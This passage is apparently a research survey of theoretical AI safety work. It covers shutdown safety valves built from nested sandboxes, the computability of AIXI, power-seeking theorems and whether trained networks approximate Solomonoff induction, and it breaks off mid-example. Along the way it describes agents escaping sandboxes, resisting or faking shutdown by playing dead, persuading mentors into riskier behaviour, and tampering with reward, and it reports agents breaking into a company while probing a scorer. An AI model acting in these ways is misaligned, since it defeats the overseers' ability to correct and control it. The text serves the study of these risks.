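*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) drops the requirement that an agent not try to cause its own shutdown. It makes shutdown the agent's primary goal and useful work its second choice. Two nested sandboxes confine the agent, with the off switch between them. Designers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weak, so that any dangerous ability also lets the agent reach the switch. For instance, if they worry about unrestricted internet access, they can set up a website that shuts the agent down when it visits. An agent without such abilities gives up on shutdown and does its work.

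Conitzer offers an informal theorem that people following this plan will never create a dangerous AI. For every dangerous level of ability, it assumes:

1. Some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test an agent between the two levels before building anything stronger.
3. That agent escapes and presses the switch at once.
4. Developers then stop building stronger agents.

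The proof is one sentence long, and nearly all the difficulty lies in the assumptions. An agent might prepare for its shutdown by building other systems to keep it off. Developers might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox until the agent goes back to work. Conitzer discusses both dangers and presents the theorem as a way to show what would have to go right.

Carey's sign error, which defeated the off-switch game, is a useful test for comparing these designs. If programmers reverse the sign of the task's utility, Nayebi's agent still asks before it acts, so a vigilant overseer can refuse. Hudson's agent accepts a correction, but may do damage before anyone sends one. A POST agent also does harm, though it won't give anything up to stop its overseers from pressing the button. Conitzer's agent offers the least protection if it is too weak to reach its switch, because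 it then works on the reversed task. The error could also be in the safety component. If Nayebi's programmers reverse the first objective, his agent no longer waits for approval, and if Hudson's programmers make the bonus negative, his agent refuses every update. Carey wanted people to rely on one small module that engineers can verify. These designs still depend on programmers getting the safety component right, though that component is smaller than a full account of human values.

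## What each relaxation costs in mathematical tractability

An agent is mathematically tractable if researchers can prove theorems about its behaviour, and computationally tractable if a program can compute its actions in a reasonable time.

Researchers can prove theorems about AIXI, but no computer can run it. A large neural network is closer to the reverse, since it runs on existing hardware but researchers can prove little about what it will do. A relaxation can also change one kind of tractability, mathematical or computational, without changing the other. In a Markov decision process, where the agent sees the whole state of its world, a program can find the best plan in polynomial time. If the agent sees only part of the state, no program can find the best long-run plan in every case, as Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of AIXI*, but researchers can still define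 that plan and prove things about it.

### How far AIXI is from being computable

Some problems that no program can solve are harder than others. No program can always tell whether a given program ever halts, but a program can guess "no", run the given program and change its guess to "yes" if that program halts. The guess changes at most once and ends up correct, though we can't always tell whether a "no" is final. Problems like this, where a program's guesses eventually settle on the right answer, are called limit-computable. Determining whether a program halts on every possible input is harder, because no program's guesses are certain to settle on the right answer.

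Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit-computable, because an ordinary computer cannot even approximate anything harder to compute. They found that how computable AIXI is depends on how we define it and on whether we require the exact best action.

| Agent | What a program can do |
|---|---|
| Near-optimal agent that knows its environment | Compute its actions |
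| Near-optimal AIXI, corrected definition | Make guesses that eventually settle |
| Exact AIXI, corrected definition | Not compute its actions; whether guesses can settle is open |
| AIXI with an infinite future, older definition | Not even make guesses that always settle, for some choices of universal machine |

AIXI is harder to compute than the agent in the top row, which only has to plan, because AIXI also has to learn which of all computable environments it is in. A short proof shows that no program can compute AIXI's actions exactly. Suppose one could. Then an environment could run that program to predict each action, giving a reward of 0 until the agent first deviates from a prediction, and 1 at every step after that. AIXI always does what the program predicts, so it keeps getting 0 and learns to expect 0. But the environment is a program, so it has some weight in AIXI's prior, say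 one in a million. Deviating is therefore worth at least a millionth, and AIXI should deviate as soon as it expects less than that from carrying on. This contradicts the assumption that the program computes AIXI's actions.

For any computable agent, someone can write a computable environment that rewards whatever the agent does not do. An agent that learns to do well in every computable environment must therefore be incomputable. To get a computable agent, researchers have to exclude some environments or require weaker performance.

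Asking for slightly less than the best action makes the mathematics much easier. If two actions are worth exactly the same, small shifts in a program's estimates of their values may keep changing which one it ranks higher, without end. If any action within a small margin of the best will do, the program can keep its current choice until another looks clearly better, and the choice eventually settles.

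The definition matters because some of AIXI's hypotheses stop producing percepts. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives a tiny reward and the world continues without further reward. An agent using the older formula picks the tiny reward, because that formula counts only rewards in futures that never end. The corrected formula counts every reward the agent receives. As long as rewards are never negative, looking further ahead can then only add to the total, which makes the value easier to approximate. The correction therefore makes the agent both more sensible and easier to compute. Discarding the hypotheses that stop producing percepts would make the probabilities tidier, but the resulting predictor is not limit-computable.

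Researchers still do not know AIXI's exact level of incomputability. For the corrected definition, there is a gap between Leike and Hutter's lower and upper bounds. Several of their hardness results also hold only for specially chosen universal machines.

Limit-computability is also a weak form of tractability, because the guesses can take arbitrarily long to settle. Learning can be similarly slow. Ebtekar and Cohen cite an earlier result that an agent's confidence that all its future rewards will be non-negative can grow more slowly than any computable function. Their own proof avoids this problem by using the agent's confidence about the near future, which usually grows much sooner.

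### What each design brought in

The table below compares seven of the designs from earlier sections. It lists only the most important loss and new assumption for each.

| Agent | Assumption changed | Kept | Lost | New assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-seeking agent | Reward is the goal | Near-optimal version is limit-computable | Any reason to do a useful task | A finite planning horizon |
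| Everitt and colleagues' learner with decoupled feedback | The reward signal is accurate | Average regret falls to zero | Results for general environments | Few corrupt states, and no traps |
| Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent | The agent can explore safely by itself | Average regret against the best mentor falls to zero | Easily recognised achievements beyond every mentor | Mentors who are always safe |
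| Reflective AIXI | No other agent is as powerful | Learns about agents like itself | Results for agents with different oracles | Everyone consults the same oracle |
| Appel and Kosoy's robust learner | An exact hypothesis is true | Regret of order $\sqrt T$ | Matching the best policy for the true environment | A partial hypothesis is true, and every episode starts afresh |
| Thornley's POST agent | Preferences are complete | Maximises expected utility with fixed weights on each length | Use of evidence about when it will shut down | Tampering with the button always uses up resources |
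| BoMAI | The agent cares about its whole future | Eventually does at least as well as its mentor | Plans that extend beyond one episode | Harmful hypotheses need more memory than the true one |

The first row draws on Leike's thesis and *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015). The 2015 paper also gives a limit-computable agent that explores enough to approach the best possible value on average over time, so changing what an agent values doesn't necessarily make it harder to compute.

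In most rows, researchers made one part of the model more realistic and idealised another. Everitt and colleagues allowed false rewards but went back to a finite world where the agent can reach any state. Appel and Kosoy allowed incomplete hypotheses but let every episode start afresh. The Golden Handcuffs agent copes with traps because it has a mentor who already knows how to avoid them.

Nobody has proved that this must happen, and the corrected definition of AIXI is a counterexample. Reflective AIXI is a partial counterexample. It represents other agents more realistically, and the proven upper limit on how hard it is to compute is lower than the one for exact AIXI, but its agents must share an imaginary device. Wyeth and colleagues show how a program can approach such a device. The program builds a partial oracle, checks in finite time that it obeys the rules for the first $k$ questions,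 and repeats this for larger and larger $k$.

The pattern may also partly reflect what researchers publish. A paper in this field usually needs a theorem, and a theorem needs assumptions, so a relaxation that produced no theorem is less likely to appear in this table.

Some of the new assumptions are easier to make true than others. Engineers can build a sealed room for BoMAI, or a test area where a robot starts over after each attempt. They may be able to find careful mentors for a narrow task. But they cannot make every agent in the world consult the same oracle, and they may be unable to check how many of a robot's readings are false. A relaxation is more useful for safety if it replaces an assumption designers cannot make true with one they can.

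### Turner's small worlds

One response to the trade-off is to study a much simpler world. In 2019 Alex Turner wanted to know why gaining power helps with so many different goals. He made little progress on the general question, so he drew small deterministic Markov decision processes on a whiteboard and proved whatever he could about them. The theorems eventually published in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cover all Markov decision processes with finitely many states, including those that involve chance.

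They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state $s$, discount factor $\gamma$ and random reward function $R$, it is

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big],$$

where $V^*_R$ is the value of the best policy for $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it already is.

In their example, an agent can shut down for good or enter one of two rooms, which it can never leave. Each room has two inner states. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either state or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay in only one state and can visit the other only for a step at a time. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent expects 0.5 per step after shutdown, because it has no choice. In the right-hand room, it can settle in the better of the two states,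 where the reward averages 2/3 per step. In the left-hand room, starting from the state where it can stay, its power is about 0.59 with $\gamma=0.9$.

These figures depend on how we draw the rewards, and some reward functions make shutdown the best choice. Turner and colleagues get round this by taking any reward function and considering every way of reassigning its rewards to the states. Suppose the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, identical except for the names of the states. Suppose also that the agent can't reach either set of states in any other way. Then at least as many of the resulting reward functions favour the first action as favour the second. Since shutdown leaves the agent with only one option, most reward functions favour avoiding it.

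The theorem concerns optimal policies and assumes the agent sees the whole state. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removes the need for optimality. It uses the example of the video game Pac-Man, in which the player can run into a ghost and die, or survive to reach an apple or a cherry. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death is best in two of them and a piece of fruit is best in four.

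This kind of counting also works for agents that don't maximise anything. Suppose such an agent has a dial with settings from 1 to 6 and runs into the ghost only on setting 1, so the other five settings keep it alive. A decision rule is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If researchers can match every setting that leads to death with $n$ settings that lead to survival, without using any setting twice, then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to survival as to death. A rule that always picks death is not retargetable, so the theorem does not cover it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more useful training methods will be more retargetable, because developers want to direct them to many tasks.

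### What the counting leaves open

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these theorems do not show that AI is likely to disempower humanity. One objection is that an agent that keeps its options open by avoiding shutdown may not want to take everyone else's resources. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. Disempowering people could even close off some options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

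His "Dreamland" example raises a more serious problem for the method. In it, designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. With nine such states and random rewards, a patient agent could expect a reward of about 0.9 per step in Dreamland, compared with about 0.67 in the right-hand room.

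If we accept this conclusion, designers can solve the shutdown problem by adding sheep-counting states. If we reject it because the agent would value all those states alike, then we learned little by counting states. The results of a small model depend heavily on how we divide the world into states, and shuffling the rewards means assuming that every state is equally likely to matter, which is rarely true of real goals.

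Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on its own values, regardless of what a shuffled version of them would favour. The theorems would help us predict its behaviour if training were about as likely to produce one shuffled version as another, but they give no reason to believe this. They do explain why so many different goals can favour staying active, which was Turner's original question.

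*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the idea more generally, using abstract decision theory instead of Markov decision processes. It concedes that in many situations no convergent notion of power ranks the agent's options, so the tendency to seek power does not help predict what the agent will do. It argues that the tendency is more useful for prediction when agents have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

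Turner gave up most of what makes AIXI's problem hard in order to prove his theorems. His optimal agent already knows its environment, including where the traps are, so it never has to explore. The later work also covers agents that learn, but only by making a weaker claim, about how many settings lead to an outcome.

### General environments or efficient algorithms

AIXI Labs keeps its environments general and accepts that its ideal agents are incomputable. Its researchers say they would study efficient algorithms with proofs for such environments if any existed, but they think requiring worst-case efficiency is too restrictive. AI has often succeeded on problems that are intractable in the worst case by learning rules of thumb that work on the cases people care about. The researchers also think a theory of safety built directly on efficient algorithms would practically have to replace deep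 learning. They plan instead to prove results about variants of AIXI and then test the ideas on agents built from language models.

Wyeth, one of the founders, provisionally holds what he calls the modest stance, that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to capture the problem of aligning a superintelligence. The organisation's open questions include how limits on computing power affect an agent's preference for simple hypotheses. This matters for the method because a guarantee about an ideal agent may not hold for an approximation of that agent. For example, the safety proof for the Golden Handcuffs agent covers every program that could recognise a new event. An approximation that left out slow programs might miss events that only those programs can recognise.

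One commenter on the announcement objected to an earlier argument about advanced agents and reward. Part of that argument concerns an agent that assists a human and must learn what she wants from her signals. The commenter found it strange to take the agent's ability to learn to its theoretical limit while keeping the human's signals as crude as possible. The objection is a fair warning about general models, since an agent may look uncontrollable partly because the model gives its overseers such limited means of guiding it.

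Kosoy also starts from AIXI, but wants efficient algorithms with regret bounds. She has shown that ruling out traps is not enough to get them for all simple environments. Suppose an agent gets no reward until it enters a 20-bit password, and has unlimited attempts. A short program plus the 20 bits of the password describes this environment completely. There are about a million possible passwords, so the agent needs about half a million attempts on average, and each extra bit doubles that number. So no algorithm can guarantee low regret in every environment with a short description unless it has a very long time to learn.

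Even an algorithm that is efficient in the number of states can be too slow, because ten objects that can each be in ten positions have ten billion possible arrangements. Kosoy is therefore looking for a way to describe environments that are rich enough to model the real world while still allowing efficient planning. So far, efficient algorithms cover only narrow classes of environments, such as the bandits she and Pathak studied. She believes most of the work remains and cannot say whether it will be finished in time.

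Part of the disagreement between AIXI Labs and Kosoy is about deep learning. AIXI Labs fears that efficient algorithms with proofs would have to replace it, in which case few developers would adopt them. Kosoy thinks it plausible that deep learning already uses something like the efficient universal prior she is looking for. If so, her theory might eventually explain existing systems.

AIXI Labs is right that a system can be capable without worst-case efficiency. A Go program can be excellent even if it plays badly in positions that never arise. But the argument is weaker for safety, because an agent that searches for high-reward plans may find exactly the rare cases in which a rule of thumb fails. A worst-case guarantee is much more valuable in those cases, which is a good reason to keep working on Kosoy's problem even if it takes longer.

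### Why relaxations may not combine

A real system violates many assumptions at once, so designers would like to combine the fixes for them. But each theorem relaxes one assumption and relies on the others. If a second relaxation removes an assumption the first proof used, that proof no longer works.

An agent can plan efficiently in a small world with traps if it knows that world completely, and it can learn efficiently in a small unknown world if there are no traps. But according to Kosoy, if the agent may face traps and doesn't know which of a few small deterministic worlds it is in, finding the best plan is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method.

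A relaxation can break one guarantee and leave another intact. Ebtekar and Cohen's bound on how often their agent hands over control for safety is proportional to $\ln(1/w_\mu)$, where $w_\mu$ is the prior weight of the true environment. If we also drop realisability, this weight may be zero, which would make the bound infinite. Their safety proof still holds because it never uses the true environment. The combined agent would leave simple new events to its mentors, but it might keep handing over control for ever, leaving them to do all the work.

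Combining deference with self-prediction is more dangerous. The Golden Handcuffs agent plans as if it will never hand over control, so it has no incentive to change what its mentor will do. Researchers who study embedded agents have good reasons to want an agent that predicts its own future, including the times when something else controls it. If the Golden Handcuffs agent could do this, it might have an incentive to change what its mentor will do.

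Suppose the agent earns 0.9 per step when it acts, and a cautious mentor, who controls a fifth of the steps, earns 0.5. The agent can give up one step's reward to persuade the mentor to adopt a riskier strategy that also earns 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.99, persuading the mentor is worth $0.99\times0.9=0.891$. The original agent expects 0.9 per step if it carries on, so it doesn't persuade the mentor. The agent that predicts the handovers expects only about 0.82 if it carries on, so it does.

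This undermines the safety theorem as well. Once the agent has talked its mentor into causing a dangerous event, the theorem no longer rules out the agent repeating it. Ebtekar and Cohen describe a similar weakness in agents that assume nobody will press their shutdown button. Such an agent may learn that its operator expects the button to work and would scrap it if the button failed, so it may play dead when someone presses it. Since shutting down reduces its reward, it may also try to persuade people or gain power so it can stop pretending. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their own agent to be more robust because it hands over control when its own estimate of future value is low. That protects it from some mistakes about the button, but it doesn't protect a mentor from an agent that has learned to predict when the mentor will take over.

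## Whether results about idealised agents hold for trained AI systems

Developers build a modern AI system by training a neural network to predict text, then using reinforcement learning to make it more useful. They don't write in a universal prior, and anything the network comes to believe or pursue is a by-product of training. A theorem about AIXI matters for such a system only if training produces something close to AIXI, or if the same problem arises for both.

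### A strong claim and a modest one

AIXI Labs believes that reinforcement-learning agents that keep learning over long horizons converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. The organisation admits that the claim needs more rigour and that it doesn't know how close these agents will get to AIXI, or how they will get there. Two open questions are how to model agents that reason about themselves as they improve, and whether some other limit-computable predictor is better than Solomonoff induction.

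A commenter on its announcement distinguished two meanings of "converge". The commenter found it plausible that theorists can define a sequence of agents that approaches AIXI, but saw little reason to believe that the systems companies train by popular methods also approach it.

Wyeth's modest stance is that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to capture the problem of aligning a superintelligence, which avoids the question of whether results about AIXI hold for trained systems. AIXI Labs describes the alignment problem as teaching an agent to act competently on our behalf without corrupting the teaching process while it is under way. Wyeth calls the solution "robustifying" reinforcement learning, and in *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* he claims that every approach to alignment faces the same obstacle.

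Suppose we prove that AIXI would tamper with its reward. Under the strong claim, this is a forecast about advanced systems, while under the modest claim it is a hypothesis that still needs testing on real ones. The modest claim could also be wrong, since the AIXI model might leave out part of the real problem, such as a body that other things can damage.

Researchers disagree about how seriously to take AIXI. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth reports that people who study the foundations of agency often use AIXI as a negative example, though Michael Cohen is an exception. He says some leading machine-learning researchers view it more kindly. Wyeth acknowledges that his career may bias him in favour of AIXI.

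AIXI predicts by Solomonoff induction and chooses actions to maximise reward. A trained system could resemble it in one of these respects and not the other, so evidence about how trained systems predict can settle only the part of the strong claim that concerns prediction.

### Whether networks predict as Solomonoff induction does

There is a good theoretical reason to expect trained systems to bear some resemblance to idealised agents. Suppose we repeatedly pick an environment $\nu$ with probability $w_\nu$, let it generate a sequence, and train a network to predict each symbol from the earlier ones. We score the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next symbol. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) explains that the predictor with the lowest average score is the Bayesian mixture of these environments with weights $w_\nu$. If the weights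 are those of the universal prior, this predictor is Solomonoff induction.

In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks on sequences generated by random computer programs. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, predicted these sequences better than the other networks did. They did worse on sequences of unfamiliar length, which later researchers attributed to how they encoded position. The experiment shows that a network can learn to approximate Solomonoff induction when its training data come from random programs, but language models learn from human text and may learn something else.

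In 2025, Wan and Mei found that fine-tuning a language model on examples it had predicted badly improved it more than fine-tuning it on examples it had predicted well. A Bayesian learner should behave this way, because surprising evidence changes its beliefs most. But almost any learner has more room to improve where it was doing badly, so the result does little to distinguish Solomonoff induction from other kinds of learning.

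Chris Mingard and colleagues measured a preference for simplicity before any training. They gave a network random parameters many times and recorded which function it computed each time. The functions took a string of bits and returned a single bit. As Sterkenburg describes the result, the probability of a function $f$ roughly followed

$$P(f)\propto 2^{-\tilde K(f)},$$

where $\tilde K(f)$ is the length of $f$'s table of outputs after compression by a standard algorithm. The universal prior has the same form, with the length of the shortest program in place of the compressed length.

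Sterkenburg finds this interesting but doubts that Solomonoff induction helps to explain it. Any computable prediction method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction under some choice of universal machine and limits on its running time, so saying that networks approximate it doesn't rule out any such method. He adds that these approximations lose the property that made Solomonoff induction special, its ability to eventually learn every computable pattern. He thinks researchers should work out which patterns a network favours and when those preferences suit the data.

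His criticism applies most strongly to the word "approximates" when it is used without further detail. Mingard and colleagues used a compression algorithm that existed before their experiment, so their result could have come out differently. But the result covers only small functions and one kind of simplicity. A network could be biased towards tables that compress well but not towards short programs in general.

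### The case that learning requires a universal prior

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) approach the question from the other direction by asking what could explain why general-purpose learners succeed at all.

Suppose a function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range. We have seen it return 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. What does it return for 0? The obvious guess is $f(x)=x$, which gives 0. But the function

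$$x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11),$$

reduced to its remainder after division by 19, fits the data equally well and gives 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit, and every possible answer for 0 is equally common among them. A learner with no initial preference between functions can therefore do no better than chance. Experience with earlier problems can't supply the preference, because predicting the next problem from earlier ones is itself a learning problem, with the same difficulty.

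Their proposal is to prefer predictors that are accessible, meaning that a short program can produce them from information already to hand. They write $q$ for everything the learner can look up, such as its own files and the contents of the web, and $M^q$ for Solomonoff induction with access to $q$. For any rival predictor $\mu_p$, which runs the program $p$, and any data $x$, they prove that

$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\ \le\ \mathrm{MI}^q(p:x)+\text{constant}.$$

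Here $L$ is the total prediction loss in bits, and $\mathrm{MI}^q(p:x)$ measures the information about the data that $p$ contains and $q$ does not. A rival $p$ can therefore do much better than $q$ only if it already contains a lot of that information. A program with next year's football results written into it would predict them better, but nobody can write that program today.

This partly answers an old complaint that Solomonoff induction's measure of simplicity depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language. Any language the learner knows is in $q$, so the learner can use it with little penalty. The answer is more limited for AIXI, because the theorem covers only prediction. An agent could satisfy the theorem and still refuse to explore because of a dogmatic prior.

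The theorem describes an ideal, so it cannot show that neural networks approximate that ideal. Ebtekar and colleagues call the evidence for this preliminary. It includes a 2024 proof by Gon Buzaglo and others that a wide network with random parameters is disproportionately likely to compute a function that a much narrower network could also compute. Narrow networks resemble short programs but are not identical to them, and Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether this bias extends to all short programs or persists under practical training.

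They also argue from the number puzzle that training data alone cannot explain why a network generalises well. A network trained on the output of random programs could still do anything on inputs it has not seen, so if it generalises well, its design or the training algorithm must already favour suitable functions.

### A test that language models failed

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) reject the comparison between large language models and Solomonoff induction. They argue that training on next-word prediction fits the model to whatever probabilities are in the data, and that more computing power improves the fit without adding a preference for short programs.

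To test this, they defined 177,591 small programs that print sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Shorter programs get more weight, so "print 1 for ever" gets about 117,000 times as much as one of the longest. They then compared language models with the simple Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code, which predicts each digit only from how often it has appeared so far.

A mixture that includes the KT code with weight $w$ never uses more than $\log_2(1/w)$ bits beyond what the KT code uses, by the same argument as the regret bound for Bayesian prediction. With a weight of 0.1, the limit is 3.32 bits. Zenil and colleagues tested 26 versions of language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, and recorded how many more bits each used than the KT code on its worst sequence of 24 digits. The best version used 4.5 extra bits, the median was 36.5 and the worst was 128.

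The limit of 3.32 bits is less informative than it looks because it depends on the chosen weight of 0.1. Solomonoff induction itself might give the KT code a much smaller weight and fall further behind. A model could therefore still have a larger limit, as Zenil and colleagues acknowledge. When they extended the sequences to 256 digits, the three models nearest the limit settled at about 7 to 13 bits, as a mixture with a smaller weight on the KT code would. Three others kept falling further behind, which is better evidence against the comparison, at least for those models.

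Another test checked whether a model's predictions could come from any weighting of the 177,591 programs, and rejected this in 80 of 91 cases. Solomonoff induction would fail that test too, because it also gives weight to programs outside the list.

Another problem with reading the models this way is that the researchers considered only the probabilities a model gave to the three digits and discarded the rest, which for one model was up to 83% of the total. By their measure, larger models came closer to the ideal in one family of models and moved further from it in another, and part of the trend disappeared when they put spaces between the digits. They conclude that they have not established any effect of size.

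In a separate experiment, a small Transformer that had seen only the first 16 bits of a sequence predicted the next 64 with 54% accuracy. A mixture of programs that favoured short ones reached 65%, and a mixture that gave every matching program the same weight reached 75%. Searching through explicit programs helped in this experiment, but preferring shorter ones did not.

Zenil and colleagues limit their conclusion to purely statistical language models. They argue that the newest systems, including Fable and Astra, also build and test explicit models and so may be better candidates for stronger forms of induction. Their disagreement with Ebtekar and colleagues is thus narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Both groups accept that the training objective alone doesn't produce the preference for simplicity, but they disagree about whether something else does.

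### Good average predictions can hide large errors

Even a network that imitates Solomonoff induction closely may not inherit its guarantees. Li and Teng measure the gap between the ideal mixture and a trained predictor by $\eta$, the average extra loss in bits over a whole sequence. In an environment of weight $w$, the ideal predictor's total squared error is at most of order $\log(1/w)$. For the trained predictor, the bound becomes

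$$\log\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w},$$

up to a constant factor, and they prove that no better bound is possible in general.

A concrete case shows why. Take an opening sequence to which the ideal mixture gives a probability of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, and suppose that in one environment the sequence always begins this way and then continues in a perfectly predictable pattern. Now spoil the predictor by making it guess at random for the next 10,485 bits whenever it sees this opening. The damage averages out to at most

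$$2^{-20}\times 10{,}485\approx 0.01 \text{ bits},$$

so the training score barely changes. In the environment that begins this way, though, the predictor makes more than ten thousand random guesses in a row.

The extra error is only of order $\eta$ when averaged over environments in proportion to their weights. Li and Teng suggest that this explains why language models can do well on benchmarks and badly on rare tasks. For safety, the rare cases matter more. For example, the proof for the Golden Handcuffs agent concerns what the agent predicts when something happens for the first time. A trained predictor could be very wrong at such moments without its developers noticing.

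Li and Teng also show that if no environment is more than $C$ times as common in use as in training, the error is at most of order $\log C + C\eta$. With $C=1{,}000$ and $\eta=0.01$, each term is about 10. Developers can therefore limit the error by adding training data for rare situations, but they have to know which ones to add.

The evidence on prediction supports a weak version of the strong claim. Networks can learn to approximate Solomonoff induction when researchers train them to, and some have a measurable bias towards simple functions. Nobody has shown that language models share AIXI's prior closely enough for its theorems to apply. Even a perfect predictor would lack the other half of AIXI, which is choosing actions to maximise expected reward.

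### Reward as a signal

AIXI treats reward as its goal. The commenter on AIXI Labs' announcement objected that, in practice, developers use reward as a signal to elicit the behaviour they want. An agent that pursues the signal itself has solved a different problem from the one its developers set. The commenter was therefore not surprised by the 2022 argument that advanced agents would intervene in the provision of reward, because that argument concerns learners for which reward never had to work as a signal.

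Alex Turner has raised a related objection, which Wyeth discusses in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*. Reward shapes a trained system's behaviour, but the system need not be trying to obtain reward. Suppose developers train a robot to leave buildings, and every exit in training has a green sign. Reward strengthens whatever led the robot to the exit. After training, the robot may pursue exits, green signs or the reward itself, since all three goals would have earned the same reward in training.

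Wyeth agrees that anyone who wants to apply safety plans for AIXI to real systems has to ask whether those systems reliably try to maximise reward. He suggests that AIXI may already capture some of this difficulty, because it too can form a wrong hypothesis about where its reward comes from, though he says he is confused about this. However, if AIXI mistakes green signs for the source of reward, it will correct itself once the reward stops, while a trained robot that values green signs has no such reason to change.

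The commenter thinks developers have settled on a fairly good solution. They train a network on human text, which makes its behaviour easier to predict, and then reward it over short episodes that people can judge. They could lengthen the episodes, but only if the reward still produced the behaviour they wanted. On this view, the relevant idealised model is an assistance game, like the off-switch game, in which an agent has to learn what a person wants. The objection therefore also counts against the modest stance, because AIXI may be too simple to pose the problem if its model leaves out the person sending the signal.

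This is the best objection to the strong claim. It describes current practice well, since developers do discard systems that visibly exploit their reward, but it is less reassuring about the future, because exploits get harder to notice as tasks get longer. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a test seemed mainly interested in how the scorer worked. This shows that trained systems can investigate how they are scored, but not that they value the score for its own sake.

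The commenter said that persuasive evidence would be a sequence of agents that get steadily better at assisting people until one starts to ignore the signal, as AIXI would. The early agents should resemble systems that developers actually train. Such a sequence would test the strong claim better than further measurements of how networks predict.

AIXI Labs' replies to other comments suggest that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. In one reply, AIXI Labs calls language models the best known approximation of AIXI. In another, it says that it won't advocate using reinforcement learning to make them more like AIXI and would, if anything, advocate against it. That position makes sense if language models so far resemble AIXI mainly in prediction and people can still choose how far to extend the resemblance.

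### Doubts about the whole approach

Richard Ngo's *Realism about rationality* (2018) questions an assumption more basic than any one feature of AIXI, namely that a simple and powerful theory of intelligence exists. It contrasts momentum, which physicists can define exactly, with evolutionary fitness, which is a useful concept but hard to define precisely for a real organism in a changing environment. If intelligence is like fitness, we may learn little about actual agents from an exact theory of ideal ones.

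Kosoy replied that a theory of a general class should be simpler than a description of one of its members. A theory of planets, for instance, doesn't need to describe Earth's coastlines. She argued that a theory of intelligent agents should likewise be simpler than a theory of human psychology. This gives a reason to expect that a clean theory exists. It doesn't show that safety researchers could use the theory to answer questions about a particular trained network, which they often need to do.

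In 2017, while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Daniel Dewey published his doubts about MIRI's research on highly reliable agents. He had done similar work himself, proposing value learners in 2011. He thought it fairly unlikely that early advanced AI systems would be understandable in that research's terms. He also noted that the research had few strong supporters among AI researchers, and he thought training systems to reason by learning from people was more promising.

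One answer is that the research is meant to make people less confused and does not have to supply parts for an AI system. AIXI Labs describes its long-term contribution this way and compares it to MIRI's historical mission. This answer is reasonable, but researchers can also become less confused about a model that no real system resembles.

Dewey's forecast looks partly right. Developers built today's systems by training on human text, as his preferred approach would suggest, and nobody explains them with the logic-based agents that MIRI studied at the time. Solomonoff induction has done better, since researchers now at least debate measurements of how closely networks resemble it. Wyeth's experience also shows that theorists should be cautious. According to a footnote to AIXI Labs' announcement, his earlier views about the limits of language models have, on the whole, not led to correct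 predictions, which is one reason he is moving towards more direct safety research.

### The worry about helping to build it

If AIXI is as dangerous as its theorists say, improving the theory might help someone build it. Another commenter asked AIXI Labs whether building a working variant would go well, and what the organisation would do with discoveries that increase AI capabilities.

AIXI Labs first replied that variants of AIXI are theoretical constructs, which it studies to find safety methods for systems based on language models. In a fuller reply, it conceded that there is some basis for concern that such research could advance AI capabilities. It said some people would argue that researchers who had thought a lot about AIXI played key roles in the companies that scaled up AI, and that an earlier startup, Q Labs, openly wants to create AIXI. It added that the only alignment research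 with no such risk is research that does nothing useful, and that engineers usually develop capabilities before theorists explain them. AIXI Labs also thinks that advanced AI will probably arrive too soon for its published work to speed it up.

That last point also weakens the case for the research, because if the theory has too little time to improve capabilities, it may also have too little time to improve safety. The organisation could answer that a warning or a simple safeguard takes less time to use than a new way to build AI. But some of its results are useful for both safety and capabilities. Ebtekar and colleagues, for example, write that developers of general-purpose systems can aim for the regret bound in their theorem, which is advice about how to make better predictors. The risk of advancing capabilities probably varies a good deal between results, and a proof about when an agent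 should defer to a mentor helps capabilities less than a theory of why networks generalise.

### Training agents to have gaps in their preferences

Several researchers have tried to apply ideas about idealised agents to trained ones. The clearest case is Thornley's proposal for agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. The proposal came directly from theorems about idealised agents and the decision to drop the completeness assumption.

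In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where an agent could choose whether a game was short or long. The agent played a series of games, and each time it repeated a length, its reward for that game shrank. It therefore got the most reward by collecting coins well at each length and varying the length it chose.

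A simplified version shows the incentive. Suppose perfect play earns 1 and each earlier choice of the same length multiplies the reward by 0.9. Over four games, an agent that always picks the long one earns

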